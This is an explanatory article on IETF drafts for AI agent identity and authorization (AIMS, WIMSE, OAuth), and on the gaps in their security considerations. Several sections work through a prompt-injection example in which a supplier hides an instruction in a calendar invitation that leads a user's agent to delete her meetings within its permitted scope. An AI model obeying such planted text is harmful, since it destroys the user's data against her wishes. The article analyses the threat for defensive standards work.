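# Security considerations in AI agent authentication drafts, and the gap between an agent's identity and the safety of its actions

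## How an AI agent gets an identity and permission to act

An AI agent is software that repeatedly uses a language model and calls tools or services until it finishes a task. Organisations use agents to read mail, rearrange calendars, query customer databases and run code, often on behalf of a particular person. Before a service answers an agent's request, it needs authentication to establish that the sender is who or what it claims to be, and authorization to determine what that sender may do.

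In 2026, several groups of engineers began drafting internet standards for how AI agents should get an identity and permission to act. The best-known proposal is *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. It is called the AIMS draft for short, after its model, the Agent Identity Management System. Its procedures let a service confirm which agent is calling and what that agent may access, but not whether the user wanted the specific action the agent is about to take.

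### The standing of an Internet-Draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is a volunteer organisation that sets technical standards for the internet. Most of its work happens in working groups. A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit. If a working group adopts the draft, its members revise it in the open until they broadly agree. After further review, the IETF can publish the result as an RFC ("Request for Comments"), a numbered document whose text never changes. Some RFCs are standards, and others only inform or advise.

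A draft, by contrast, lapses after six months unless its authors submit a new version. Another document may replace it or make it obsolete at any time, and it carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress". Kasselman and colleagues announced their first version on 2 March 2026. The fourth, numbered -03 because the count begins at 00, is dated 6 July 2026 and was due to expire on 7 January 2027. By 9 September 2026, a working group had adopted the text and a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it.

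That working group is Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). Its foundational documents, which cover identifiers, credentials, mutual TLS and signed messages, were all still drafts when the group met in July 2026, according to the IETF's meeting notes. By contrast, OAuth 2.0, the permission system the AIMS draft relies on, has been an RFC since 2012.

### The agent as a workload

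Suppose Alice, an office worker, asks an agent to move Thursday's meeting with a supplier to a free hour next week. The agent sends a language model Alice's request, the agent's standing instructions, and descriptions of the tools the agent can call. The model returns text that selects a tool, here a search of next week's calendar. The agent runs the search, adds the calendar entries to the earlier text, and sends it all to the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output, or a rule in the agent's own code, indicates that the job is complete, and the agent then gives Alice an answer. A scheduled job or another agent can also start the loop.

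The model in this loop only produces text, which an ordinary program turns into calendar requests. Kasselman and colleagues therefore give the identity to the program. They treat the agent as a workload, which the WIMSE charter, IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, defines as "a running instance of software executing for a specific purpose". Cloud operators have issued names and keys to workloads for years. In the minutes of a June meeting, IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argues that excitement about AI has created an illusion that everything is new, when AI is software and engineers are not starting from scratch. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account of the draft's origins, similarly describes an industry that had enough standards but an "assembly gap".

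Some working group participants object to treating agents as workloads. At the July meeting, one declined to support the draft because he thought it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload. Yaron Sheffer raised a practical objection in a June review, quoted in full in Bu (2026), *Re: Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth*. He argued that the model suits a company that builds, runs and inspects its own agents much better than one that rents agents from a vendor, because the customer may be unable to inspect the agent, put credentials into it or control when its identity ends.

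*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, had already described the same weakness. An agent that crosses company boundaries must prove its identity to parties that cannot see the machines it runs on. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) offers a partial remedy for platforms that host many agents for each customer. The platform signs a statement about each agent, and the receiving side decides once whether to trust that platform's signing keys. An agent can still be treated as a program with a name, but the draft works best inside a single organisation, where Alice's request takes place.

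### The layers of the AIMS model

Kasselman and colleagues arrange the parts of their model in a stack, where each layer depends on guarantees from the layers below it. The table starts with the bottom layer.

| Layer | What it provides | Main standards |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique name for the agent | WIMSE identifier, often in SPIFFE form |
| Credentials | Proof that the agent controls the name | Certificates and signed identity tokens from WIMSE and SPIFFE |
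| Provisioning | Issue and renewal of credentials while the agent runs | SPIFFE |
| Authentication | Presentation of the proof to another party | Mutual TLS, WIMSE proof tokens, HTTP Message Signatures |
| Authorization | Limited permission to use a service | OAuth 2.0 |
| Monitoring, observability and remediation | Records, warnings and withdrawal of access | OpenID Shared Signals Framework |

Policy is the set of rules and settings for the whole stack, and compliance measures behaviour across the stack against those rules. The draft leaves the content of both to each organisation.

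### One request from start to finish

Alice's agent first needs a name. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a widely deployed scheme for naming workloads. Its identifiers have the form spiffe://trust-domain/path, where the trust domain is the area in which one authority issues names, typically a company or part of one. The draft requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for the lifetime of the workload identity because permissions and logs refer to it.

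Before the agent receives credentials, a provisioning component examines the environment it runs in. The draft's term for this is posture assessment. The component may check which machine or cluster the program runs on, whether the software matches its expected fingerprint, where the software came from, or what evidence the hardware can supply. One of these signals may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent may need several independent signals. Kasselman and colleagues prescribe no particular method, so two agents with equally valid credentials may have passed checks of very different strength.

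If the check succeeds, the component issues a credential, which is data that lets its holder prove an identity. The credential ties the agent's name to a pair of cryptographic keys, because any program can claim a name. The agent keeps the private key and signs with it, and anyone with the public key can verify the signatures. The credential must carry an expiry time, and it should be short-lived and renewed automatically, so that a thief who copies it has little time to use it.

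The language model must also have no access to the agent's credentials. Sheffer asked for this rule in his June review, arguing that the model is the part of the agent most open to manipulation, and the July version includes it. Bu proposed a stricter arrangement, in which a separate component holds the keys, does the signing, and can refuse the narrow requests it receives from the model's side.

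The draft offers two main ways for an agent to authenticate with its credential. The first is mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the agent presents one too, and each side proves that it holds the private key that matches its certificate. But many companies place proxies or gateways between a program and the service it calls. These end one encrypted connection and open another, so the agent's certificate may never reach the service. The second way avoids this problem by having the agent sign the message, so that the signature travels with the request through any proxies. However, a signed message is not tied to a particular connection, so someone who copies it might send it again. The usual defences are a short lifetime, a named recipient and a unique number that the recipient accepts only once.

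The service can now identify which agent is calling, but it still has no evidence that Alice agreed to anything. OAuth 2.0 provides that evidence. It defines four roles. Alice is the resource owner, the agent is the client, the calendar service is the resource server, and an authorization server manages the approval. Alice logs in to the authorization server, usually in a browser, sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The authorization server then sends the agent a temporary code. The agent authenticates to that server with its own credential and exchanges the code for an access token, a data object that grants limited access to a service.

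An access token often takes the form of a JSON Web Token, a short list of labelled values under the authorization server's signature. An invented one for Alice's agent, cut down to five fields, might contain this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "spiffe://acme/agents/scheduler",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "acme-calendar",
  "scope": "calendar.read calendar.write",
  "exp": 1788264000
}
```

The client_id field identifies the agent. The sub (subject) field identifies the person or system the agent is acting for. The aud (audience) field names the service that should accept the token, so the company's mail server should reject this one. The scope field lists the kinds of access the token grants, here reading and changing calendar entries. The exp field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the number above is noon, Universal Time, on 1 September 2026.

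The agent sends the token with its request to move the meeting. The calendar service verifies the token's signature and checks that the service is the intended audience, that the token has not expired and that its scope covers changes to the calendar. The service may then apply its own rules, such as allowing staff to edit only their own calendars. Some authorization servers issue tokens that other services cannot read. A service that receives such a token queries the authorization server to learn whether it is still valid and what it permits.

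### Acting for a user and acting on its own account

Alice's case is an example of delegation, in which one principal (a person, organisation or program whose identity or authority matters to a security decision) authorises another to act for it, and both remain identifiable. The token identifies Alice in one field and the agent in another, so the calendar's log can show that the agent made the change and that Alice had authorised it.

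Some agents act on their own behalf rather than for a user. For example, a program that tidies a company's file store every night has no user present to approve its requests. It authenticates to the authorization server with its own credential and receives a token directly, through OAuth's client credentials grant. The token's subject is normally the agent itself, and its permissions are those an administrator has given the agent.

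Both arrangements differ from the common shortcut of giving an agent the user's password. If Alice types her password into the agent, it can log in as her and do everything she can, and the calendar service cannot distinguish the agent from her. South reports that services often cannot tell agents' actions from their users' actions, which leaves investigators unable to determine afterwards who did what. He wants delegation to replace this impersonation.

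The other shortcut is an API key, a fixed string that a service accepts from whoever presents it. Kasselman and colleagues call such keys an antipattern for agent identity because they are not cryptographically tied to their holder, convey no identity, tend to stay valid for a long time and are awkward to replace. If five agents share one key, the service cannot tell them apart, and an administrator cannot block one without cancelling the key for all five.

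### What these checks leave open

Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent reads so that its model follows them. In Alice's example, the supplier could write in a calendar invitation's description that the assistant should delete every other meeting that week, and the model might treat this as part of its task.

The agent would then send the deletions under its own name, with a fresh credential and a token that Alice had approved. The calendar.write scope allows it to delete ten meetings as well as move one. Keeping credentials away from the model would stop the supplier from tricking it into revealing a key, but he could still get the agent to use the key for him.

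An attack like this raises three questions about the drafts. The first is why the drafts left the threats unstated. An internet standard uses its Security Considerations section to set out which attacks it addresses and what risk remains, but in the first version of the AIMS draft that section contained only the words "TODO Security". The second is what a full statement would contain for an agent with delegated authority, including who might attack it, how, and which parts of the system everyone assumes can be trusted. The third is what remains undecided about a single action once a service knows exactly which agent is asking and has confirmed that the agent has permission.

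## What the early drafts said about security

Every RFC needs a Security Considerations section, and Rescorla and Korver (2003), in *Security Considerations Guidelines* (RFC 3552), set out what it must contain. RFC 3552 is also labeled BCP 72, as part of Best Current Practice, the IETF's series of recommended practices. According to the IETF's *BCP 72*, the label now also covers RFC 9416, which deals only with the temporary numbers that protocols use to tell messages or connections apart. Nir and Westerlund (2016), in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, proposed a rewrite of the general guidance, but their draft expired and the 2003 text still applies.

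### What the section has to contain

A protocol doesn't have to withstand every attack, but authors must state which attacks they consider out of scope and why. For attacks in scope, they must state which ones the protocol stops and which still work against it. Rescorla and Korver require authors to consider at least eavesdropping, replay (sending a copied message again), the insertion, deletion or modification of messages, and attacks in which someone intercepts messages between the two parties. Authors must also describe the denial-of-service attacks that could disable the protocol and explain why they didn't prevent them.

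The next topic after the attacks is residual risk, meaning whatever can still go wrong once the defences are in place. For example, a programmer may implement the protocol incorrectly, or an attacker may take over a system it depends on. Rescorla and Korver ask for particular care where the loss of one system, such as an authority that issues certificates, would bring down everything else.

If the protocol authenticates anyone, its specification must state what the authentication depends on. The sample text in RFC 3552 says the old Unix password login is secure only to the extent that an attacker finds it hard to guess or obtain a password of at most eight characters. It then describes how an attacker might obtain one, such as by listening to unencrypted logins. A comparable statement for Alice's agent might be that the calendar service can rely on the agent's name only if the provisioning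 component checked the right program and no one else can use that program's private key.

Authors can't assume a friendly network either. Rescorla and Korver distrust the "walled garden" behind a company firewall because protocols designed for closed networks later end up on the open internet, firewalls let through more and more general-purpose traffic, and some of the most serious attackers are insiders. The security considerations section must therefore consider use across the global internet and between organisations, or justify leaving it out. This matters for the AIMS draft, whose model fits a single organisation best.

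For a document assembled from other standards, the most important rule is about combining protocols. A document that says a protocol should run over another security protocol must also specify what protection that other protocol should provide and what properties the combined system has.

One of Rescorla and Korver's examples shows why. Suppose a program opens an encrypted TLS connection to a server without checking the server's certificate. The user then logs in by answering a challenge, which proves they know the password without sending it. An attacker can set up one encrypted connection with the user and another with the real server, and pass the challenge and the answer between them. After the login, the attacker can read everything on the connection. The encryption and the challenge both work, but the combination is less secure than either appears to be. To prevent the attack, the client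 has to verify the server's certificate.

A good security section can be blunt about weaknesses. RFC 821, an early standard for sending email, had no security section because the IETF did not yet require one. Its successor, RFC 2821, states that even fairly casual users can forge messages that will deceive a naive recipient. Rescorla and Korver reprint that text as an example and add to it where they think it falls short.

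### From a placeholder to two paragraphs

The AIMS draft had predecessors. In January 2026, Kasselman and Lombardo circulated an agent-to-agent draft with a very similar outline. It was unfinished, and its headings for policy and compliance still carried the note "Discuss". On 28 February, Ni and Liu (2026) published the third version of *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents*, a Huawei proposal to use the same workload standards to give agents independent identities and manage their credentials.

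The first AIMS version followed two days later. It contained "TODO Security" and a placeholder for the privacy section, although the authorization chapter already included several paragraphs about privacy. The table shows what happened next.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Security Considerations section | Other changes that affect security |
|---|---|---|---|
| -00 | 2 March | "TODO Security" | First version |
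| -01 | 30 March | Probably the same placeholder | None listed |
| -02 | 1 June | Two paragraphs pointing to other standards | Login methods that resist phishing; checks on the agent's environment become part of provisioning; a passage on the agent's task |
| -03 | 6 July | Same two paragraphs | The language model must have no access to credentials |

The entry for -01 is inferred from the draft's history, which lists only one change for that version, the addition of Nick Steele of OpenAI as an author, and records the security section update under -02. The second version, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), also still had the placeholder for privacy.

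The June version of *AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026) replaced "TODO Security" with about ninety words. According to the first paragraph, the document combines existing specifications, and the security considerations of each one "apply in full". The second paragraph refers readers to two further OAuth documents. RFC 9700, published in January 2025, collects the threats and defences that have emerged since the original OAuth standards. The FAPI 2.0 Security Profile is a stricter version of OAuth for applications that need high security.

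The only new reference here was to FAPI. The March version's authorization chapter already applied RFC 9700 to requesting and using access tokens.

"Each referenced specification" also covers many documents. In the July version, Kasselman and colleagues list 40 normative references, the documents an implementer is supposed to need. Eleven of them are Internet-Drafts, so their security sections may still change. The draft lists a few others, including the Agent Payments Protocol, but never discusses them. The two paragraphs do not specify what protection each standard contributes or what properties the combination has, so it is unclear whether "apply in full" can meet the rule in RFC 3552.

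Any further change to the section is now a matter for the working group's successor draft.

### Security advice elsewhere in the draft

The March version has a "TODO Security" placeholder, but its chapters on credentials, authentication, authorization and monitoring contain a fair amount of security advice, much of it specific.

Some of this advice is about stolen credentials. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes for credentials and reject static API keys. They also suggest, but do not require, keeping private keys in dedicated hardware or in an isolated part of the processor, where they are harder for an intruder to copy.

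The early drafts require implementers to consider replay when an agent signs its messages. One method they recommend, the WIMSE proof token, ties the agent's proof to a particular message. Besides the usual defences against replay, the proof token contains a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the agent's identity token.

The other method signs selected parts of a web request. The March version said the signed request target would "likely cover what you'd expect". The July version instead warns that the request target typically covers only the path and query, the part of a web address after the server's name. Unless the agent also signs the server's name, someone who intercepts the request could redirect it to a different server without invalidating the signature.

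The most detailed attack in the draft targets a service made up of several smaller programs. Suppose one program passes Alice's access token to the next, and the token ends up in a log file or a crash report. Anyone who finds it there can start a new request with different details, such as a larger payment. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend that the service exchange the access token for a transaction token before passing anything on. A transaction token records who made the request, what it was for, and details such as the amount. A thief cannot alter those details or use the token for another transaction, and it soon expires. For similar reasons, a tool should not forward the access token it received from an agent to the services behind it.

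The draft is stricter about human approval than many users would expect. An authorization server may require the user's explicit confirmation for a request and ask for it through a notification on the user's phone. If the agent asks in its own window instead, a click on "Allow" does not count as authorization by itself. The agent must use that click to obtain approval from the authorization server before it proceeds. The draft suggests a protocol called CIBA for this, but acknowledges that it is a poor fit when the need for confirmation arises in the middle of a task, and that more design work may be necessary.

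Then there are the records. Organisations must keep logs that reveal tampering, and each entry has to include at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the person or system it was acting for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the decision
- the time and a number that links related events
- the results of security checks that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

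Services that receive a warning, such as notice of a revoked session, must stop without undue delay relying on earlier decisions. Monitoring systems should also look for replay, unexpected sequences of actions, and confused deputies, which are programs tricked into using their legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

Alice's agent would be a confused deputy if it obeyed the supplier's hidden instruction to delete her meetings. The log would accurately record every deletion, with the agent's name, Alice's name, the calendar and the decision to allow the action. But the log isn't required to include the task Alice set or the text the model read just before each deletion, so an investigator could establish what the agent did and still not know why. A monitoring system might notice the unusual run of deletions, but some meetings would already be gone.

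### What the authors put out of scope

The biggest omission is a standard for the policy that every organisation needs for its agents. Since the first version, Kasselman and colleagues have deliberately put both the policy model and the format of policy documents out of scope, and they recommend against standardising them in this specification. They argue that the right settings depend heavily on the deployment, its risks and local regulation. An organisation may write its policy in any format, provided that it tracks versions, people can review the policy and every component can apply it consistently.

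This is a reasonable division of labour, since no standards body can know how many meetings a scheduling agent should be able to delete at one company. But companies can follow the draft and still set very different limits. One could let Alice's agent delete a single meeting per request and require her confirmation for more. Another could accept any deletion from an agent whose token has the calendar.write scope. The supplier's attack would do far more damage at the second company.

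The criteria for judging compliance are also out of scope, as is communication within or between the tools and services that an agent calls. From June onwards, the step that turns an agent's task into a list of permissions is out of scope too.

The draft leaves all these functions to someone else, but RFC 3552 calls for a list of excluded attacks, with reasons. Someone who reads that the policy format is out of scope still can't tell whether an agent misled by a calendar invitation is meant to be the draft's problem, the calendar service's or nobody's.

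### How reviewers responded

Outside the IETF, the website API Evangelist welcomed the draft's central claim that the problem of agent identity is mostly solved and the industry is reinventing the solution. The draft's presenters made a similar argument at the 3 June meeting, saying that identity has to be solved before anyone can reason about authorization, according to the minutes, IETF (2026).

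The two paragraphs on security had been public for more than a month by the July meeting, but no questions about them appear in the IETF meeting notes.

Participants in the same session did consider attacks. Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could strip an optional signature from a message protected by HTTP signatures, and whether the error messages in a proposal for checking several credentials at once might reveal information to an attacker. Another participant thought that proposal resembled credential replay. A third objected that a scheme for sending evidence about a workload's environment needed to be tied to the particular session. One of the chairs pointed out that WIMSE, although outside the IETF's Security Area, has a technical adviser to keep its work focused on security.

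All these questions, much like the minimum list in RFC 3552, concern someone who alters a message, copies it or learns too much from it. The supplier in Alice's example sends an ordinary invitation without doing any of those things, and the agent's requests arrive intact.

In June, Bu cited prompt injection on the mailing list as one reason to give the credentials to a separate component. The July version does not adopt that design. Its chapter on provisioning includes a rule that keeps credentials away from the model. The same chapter contains the draft's only mention of prompt injection, as a way to trick the model into disclosing credentials. The draft does not discuss injected text that leads an agent to make a request its token allows.

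## Why the threats are left for later, and whether other standards cover them

Neither the AIMS announcement nor the draft's list of changes explains why the threat analysis is missing. Readers have to piece the reasons together from messages, slides, reviews and the draft's successive versions. Some of the reasons are well documented, and others are guesses that fit the evidence.

### Reasons for leaving the section empty

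The words "TODO Security" almost certainly came from a template. Many IETF authors start from one that Martin Thomson maintains on GitHub. It has "TODO Introduction" in the introduction and "TODO Security" in the security section, followed by the sentence "This document has no IANA actions" (IANA keeps the registries of names and numbers that protocols use). In January, *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026) still had "TODO Introduction". The March AIMS draft had "TODO Security" and the IANA sentence, both word for word. Neither draft mentions the template, so this is an inference, and it explains the wording but not the decision to publish with it.

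The privacy placeholder is more revealing because the template has no privacy section, so someone typed it by hand. This suggests that the authors knew the end of the document was unfinished. In the version Kasselman submitted in March, the placeholder reads "TODO Privacy but there's also Section 15...". That note is itself in Section 15, and the draft's privacy advice was in Section 10.8.

There is direct evidence that Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) wanted to publish early. They told the OAuth working group that they were sharing the draft there because much of it relies on that group's work. They had also sent it to WIMSE and to the agent-to-agent mailing list, and welcomed comments. One declared aim of the draft was to identify gaps in existing standards, which is easier with many readers.

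Later in March, Kasselman and colleagues took the draft to DISPATCH, the IETF group that decides where new proposals should go. They wrote in their slides that AI was "exploding" and that guardrails were needed as soon as possible. The last slide listed three options for the work: an existing working group, a new one, or sponsorship by an area director, one of the people who manage the IETF's technical areas. Two more authors had joined by June, and WIMSE later adopted the draft.

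Deadlines probably mattered too. The IETF stops accepting drafts about two weeks before each of its main meetings, and the first AIMS version and the July version appeared on the deadlines, 2 March and 6 July. The June version came out two days before a WIMSE meeting about the draft. Five of the other drafts that Kasselman and colleagues cite are also dated 2 March or 6 July. It wouldn't be surprising if Kasselman and colleagues left a section unfinished to meet a deadline, but they haven't said so.

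The IETF's process did not require the security section to be filled in sooner. The rule that every document needs one applies to RFCs, and reviewers from the Security Area normally read a document near the end, when a working group considers it finished. The status page for the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, last updated on 9 September, listed no document shepherd or responsible area director, the people who guide a document through its final reviews. Kasselman and colleagues may have been counting on the late review, but that is a guess.

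Others started on the threats right away. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) is dated 6 March, four days after the first AIMS version. A threat modelling subgroup within the foundation's community group on AI identity produced it to answer questions from NIST, the US standards agency, about the security of AI agents. The *Minutes for IETF 125 AI Agent Security Side Meeting* record about 40 people in the room and 60 online at a session that month whose agenda included a gap analysis of current security standards. Sweeney (2026) wrote to the WIMSE list on 11 March about a recently disclosed vulnerability that affected the draft's treatment of delegation, and about an architectural failure that its security considerations did not address. AIMS may have left its threat model for later because one was expected from work like this, but the draft's announcement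 mentions no such plan.

A better excuse for the March version is that the design was still changing. In January, Kasselman and Lombardo required credentials to be ephemeral. By July the rule was only that credentials should be short-lived, although they still needed an expiry time. The January draft also required agents to use the AuthZEN protocol whenever they asked a separate component for an access decision. By July, AuthZEN appeared only in the list of references.

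In the June review that Bu quotes, Yaron Sheffer found several larger gaps in the draft. It didn't explain when an agent needs an OAuth token in addition to its WIMSE identity, or whether both should name the same subject. It covered how an agent gets and renews credentials, but not what happens to its name and credentials after it is retired. Sheffer also noticed a loop in which an agent or tool can exchange an access token for a transaction token, then exchange that for another access token. Transaction tokens have no standard scope field, so it is unclear how the limits on Alice's permission would carry over. The July version still allows the loop and still covers only how credentials are issued and renewed.

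It is hard to list the attacks on a handover whose rules are still undecided, but trying to list them is a good way to discover that the rules are undecided. Asking what a thief could gain from exchanging a transaction token, for example, would soon have led to Sheffer's question about scope.

The draft's only stated reason concerns policy, which it describes as too dependent on each deployment to standardise. Sheffer did not think this was enough. He pointed out that the OAuth community has long taken the same position, and argued that the important question is whether organisations need a common policy language to work together. Multi-agent systems cross company boundaries, so he expected even small deployments to need automated policy management. He asked the authors either to cover policy between organisations or to explain why no standard was needed. The July version repeats the March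 explanation word for word.

This argument only justifies leaving out a policy. Companies may reasonably disagree about how many meetings an agent should be allowed to delete, but the supplier's hidden instruction works the same way at all of them. The draft could have described that attack without setting a deletion limit for any company.

The draft's issue tracker adds little. Six entries in the list of changes link to numbered issues, including the entries for the new section on the agent's task and the rule that keeps credentials away from the model, but the entry "Update Security Considerations section" has no link.

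### How OAuth's threat analysis caught up

OAuth 2.0 is the obvious precedent for postponing a threat model. RFC 6749 defined the protocol in October 2012 and included a substantial security chapter, but referred readers to a companion document, RFC 6819, for the full analysis. RFC 6819 came out only three months later, in January 2013. It assumes a strong attacker who can listen to all traffic between the client and the servers and might persuade two of the parties to conspire against a third.

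In 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. They built a mathematical model of browsers, servers and the protocol, assumed that everyone followed the known security advice, and tried to prove that OAuth was secure. In the process, they found four attacks. After adding fixes to the model, they completed the proof.

One of the four, the mix-up attack, affects a client that works with several authorization servers. Suppose a website lets people connect an account through either of two servers, and an attacker runs one of them. In a common version of the attack, the steps are:

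1. A user chooses the attacker's server, and the website makes a note of the choice.
2. The attacker's server immediately redirects the browser to the honest server.
3. The user sees a familiar page and approves the request.
4. The honest server sends the website a code to exchange for an access token.
5. The website consults its note and sends the code to the attacker's server.

The attacker now has a code that the honest server issued for the user's account, and can try to use it to gain access. The attacker got the code without breaking any encryption or stealing a password. The honest server and the website both followed the standard, which did not require the website to check which server the code came from.

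RFC 9700, which Fett co-wrote, followed in January 2025, more than twelve years after OAuth 2.0. It tells clients that use several authorization servers to defend against mix-up attacks. It also forbids clients from collecting the user's password and trading it for an access token, and advises against the method that returns a token directly through the browser. These were two of the four original ways to get a token, and developers had spent a decade building both into their products. According to machine-generated minutes, *oauth* (2025), the working group was discussing updates to its security advice again in July 2025.

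Threat analysis takes more work to act on when it arrives after the software, but early analysis can also miss attacks. RFC 6819, OAuth's threat model, was hardly late, yet it missed the mix-up attack. That attack depends on a client that uses several authorization servers. When RFC 6819 was written, a client typically dealt with one, which its developers had chosen in advance. The threat model became outdated because people began to use OAuth among parties that the model didn't cover.

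This matters for AIMS because Kasselman and colleagues expect agents to reach services behind many different authorization servers, and they allow an agent to discover those servers at runtime, without prior configuration. An implementer who follows RFC 9700 will find the defence against mix-up there, so referring to another standard works in this case.

### The argument from inheritance

It is true that the security considerations of every standard AIMS uses "apply in full". It doesn't follow that they are sufficient. To get that conclusion, a defender of the draft needs something like the following argument:

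1. Each component standard has already analysed its own threats.
2. Combining the standards adds no new party and no new assumption.
3. The existing analyses are therefore sufficient for the combination.

Kasselman and colleagues don't state this explicitly, and they may not believe all of it. The claim about the components is roughly right for the finished RFCs, but less so for the Internet-Drafts. The claim that nothing new comes in is the weak point.

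Jeff Lombardo, one of the draft's authors, gives reasons to doubt this in IDPro's article on the draft. He argues that agents are workloads but have a different risk profile. An ordinary program can make only a fixed set of requests, while an agent chooses its tools and their order as it runs, through reasoning that did not exist at deployment. A single task may also take it through several companies' systems. Lombardo compares an agent with badly bound credentials to a privileged insider who leaves no audit trail.

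The AIMS diagram by Kasselman and colleagues shows this more clearly, because it places the language model outside the agent and counts it, like the tools, as a protected resource. In OAuth, a resource server such as Alice's calendar service only answers requests, and the client decides what to request next. In an agent, the model's answer determines the next request. The diagram therefore gives the component that chooses the action the role of a service that only supplies data.

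OAuth's analysts had little reason to consider a resource server that directs its client. They worried about dishonest resource servers mainly because one could steal an access token and use it elsewhere. A language model in that role can cause harm without the token. Its answers also depend on the text the agent has collected, so everyone who wrote some of that text has a small influence on the decision. Alice's supplier, for example, can influence it by sending her an invitation.

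### What OAuth's attackers can do

RFC 9700 defines five classes of attacker, labeled A1 to A5, that OAuth should at least withstand. Attackers from different classes may work together.

| Class | What the attacker can do | Example with Alice |
|---|---|---|
| A1, web attacker | Run websites, browsers, clients and servers, and lure users to any web address | A fake scheduling app asks Alice for access |
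| A2, network attacker | Also listen to, change, forge or block traffic that cryptography doesn't protect | Someone controls the Wi-Fi in a café |
| A3 | Read the authorization server's response, which may contain the code | Another app on her phone intercepts the code |
| A4 | Read the request that starts the approval | Someone sees the request in a browser log |
| A5 | Obtain an access token | Someone takes over a service that receives her token |

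The supplier doesn't need to control the network, and he never sees a code, a request for approval or a token, which leaves only the web attacker. A web attacker can send an invitation, so in one sense the supplier belongs to this class. But he uses those powers differently from the web attacker in RFC 9700, who succeeds by running a dishonest client or server, or by misleading a user's browser.

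The closest case is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page loaded in a browser that isn't itself malicious makes it send a request the user never intended. OAuth defends against this by tying each response to the session in which the client began the request. If an attacker forces his own response into the user's browser, it won't match any session the client started, and the client rejects it.

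The request from Alice's agent passes this check. Alice started the approval herself, the authorization server issued the token to the right agent, and that agent wrote the request to delete her meetings. The check detects requests that come from the wrong source, so it misses a request from the right agent with the wrong contents.

None of the five classes describes an honest client that follows instructions in the content it reads. The nearest substitute is a dishonest client, which RFC 9700 does allow for. A dishonest client with Alice's approval can do anything the token permits until it expires, so the authorization server should issue narrow tokens. This advice is correct and limits the damage, but an agent with calendar.write could still delete every meeting she has, and the advice offers no way to tell that deletion from the change Alice wanted.

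### Whether this is a problem for an authentication standard

Defenders of the draft can reasonably reply that applications, not an authentication standard, should govern what an agent does with its permission. If someone phones Alice and tricks her into deleting her own meetings, the login system isn't at fault. TLS secures connections to fraudulent websites as well as to banks, and no one thinks its designers should have judged the contents. If a standard had to solve prompt injection first, it would never be published, and services would go on accepting shared keys.

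The reply doesn't settle the matter, because AIMS covers authorization as well as authentication. Authorization is in the draft's title, and Kasselman and colleagues also ask that monitoring systems look for confused deputies. They set rules for when a user's click counts as approval, and they claim that an Agent Identity Management System gives agents access "at the right time for the right reason". A calendar service can use the token to check the time but not the reason, because nothing in the token records what Alice wanted beyond the kinds of access she approved.

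Sheffer made a similar point about human approval. Ordinary two-factor login asks the user for confirmation because an outsider may have stolen the password. With an agent, he wrote, the main concern is that the agent itself may act outside its authorised scope, and the draft should discuss user consent with that threat in mind. The supplier's attack is even harder to address, because the agent stays within its scope.

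Even if the defenders are right that someone else is responsible for preventing the attack, the draft should still name the attack under RFC 3552 and give that reason for excluding it. It could do so in a sentence or two, stating that a manipulated agent can make any request its token permits, that the standards in the document do not prevent this, and that the operator or the service must.

### A test for borrowed guarantees

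*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft from July with no official standing, proposes a stricter way to refer to other standards. A protocol specification would include a table, called the verifier matrix, with one row for each security claim the protocol relies on. Each row would name the data that carries the claim, the party that checks it, what the claim is tied to, how that party knows the claim is still current, and what happens if the check fails.

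Under Bu's rules, an inherited mechanism counts as a guarantee only if the draft states the dependency and the failure behaviour. To complete a row, the draft must name the other document and either identify who does the checking there or declare that part out of scope. Even then, nobody may use a row marked as inherited as evidence that the current draft fully specifies the property. Bu's test case "inherited mechanism absent" covers drafts that rely on another component without explaining what happens when it is unavailable.

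Bu leaves it to others to apply the matrix to existing drafts. For the July AIMS version and a basic claim about Alice's agent, a row might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Alice has authorised this agent to read and change her calendar (C-003, delegated scope) |
| Carrier | The access token, mainly its client_id, sub and scope fields |
| Verifier | The calendar service |
| Verification rule | Validate the token or query the authorization server, then use the two identifiers and the other fields to decide |
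| Layer | Authorization |
| Binding | The agent and Alice, preferably also one service; no firm rule for tying the token to the agent's key or to one action |
| Freshness | Expiry time, plus warnings of withdrawn access if the service subscribes to them |
| Failure behaviour | Stop relying on the token after a warning; OAuth governs invalid tokens; no rule for a service that gets no warnings |
| Implementation status | Implemented externally, in OAuth software |
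| Specification status | Inherited |
| External dependency | OAuth 2.0, its token formats and the OpenID Shared Signals Framework |
| Evidence reference | None |

Most of the row is in good order, and the draft names its dependencies, but the entry on binding could mislead a reader. If a token isn't tied to the agent's key, anyone who finds it can use it. Kasselman and Lombardo's January version referred to DPoP, a method for proving that a token's holder has the right key. The July reference list no longer includes DPoP. It does include a standard that ties tokens to mutual TLS certificates, but the text uses that standard only for the agent's login to the authorization server.

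RFC 9700 recommends tying tokens to keys, so an engineer who reads all of the referenced documents will find that advice. But one who builds from the AIMS text alone may issue tokens that anyone who steals them can use, without breaking any explicit rule in the draft. A completed row would have made this gap easy to see.

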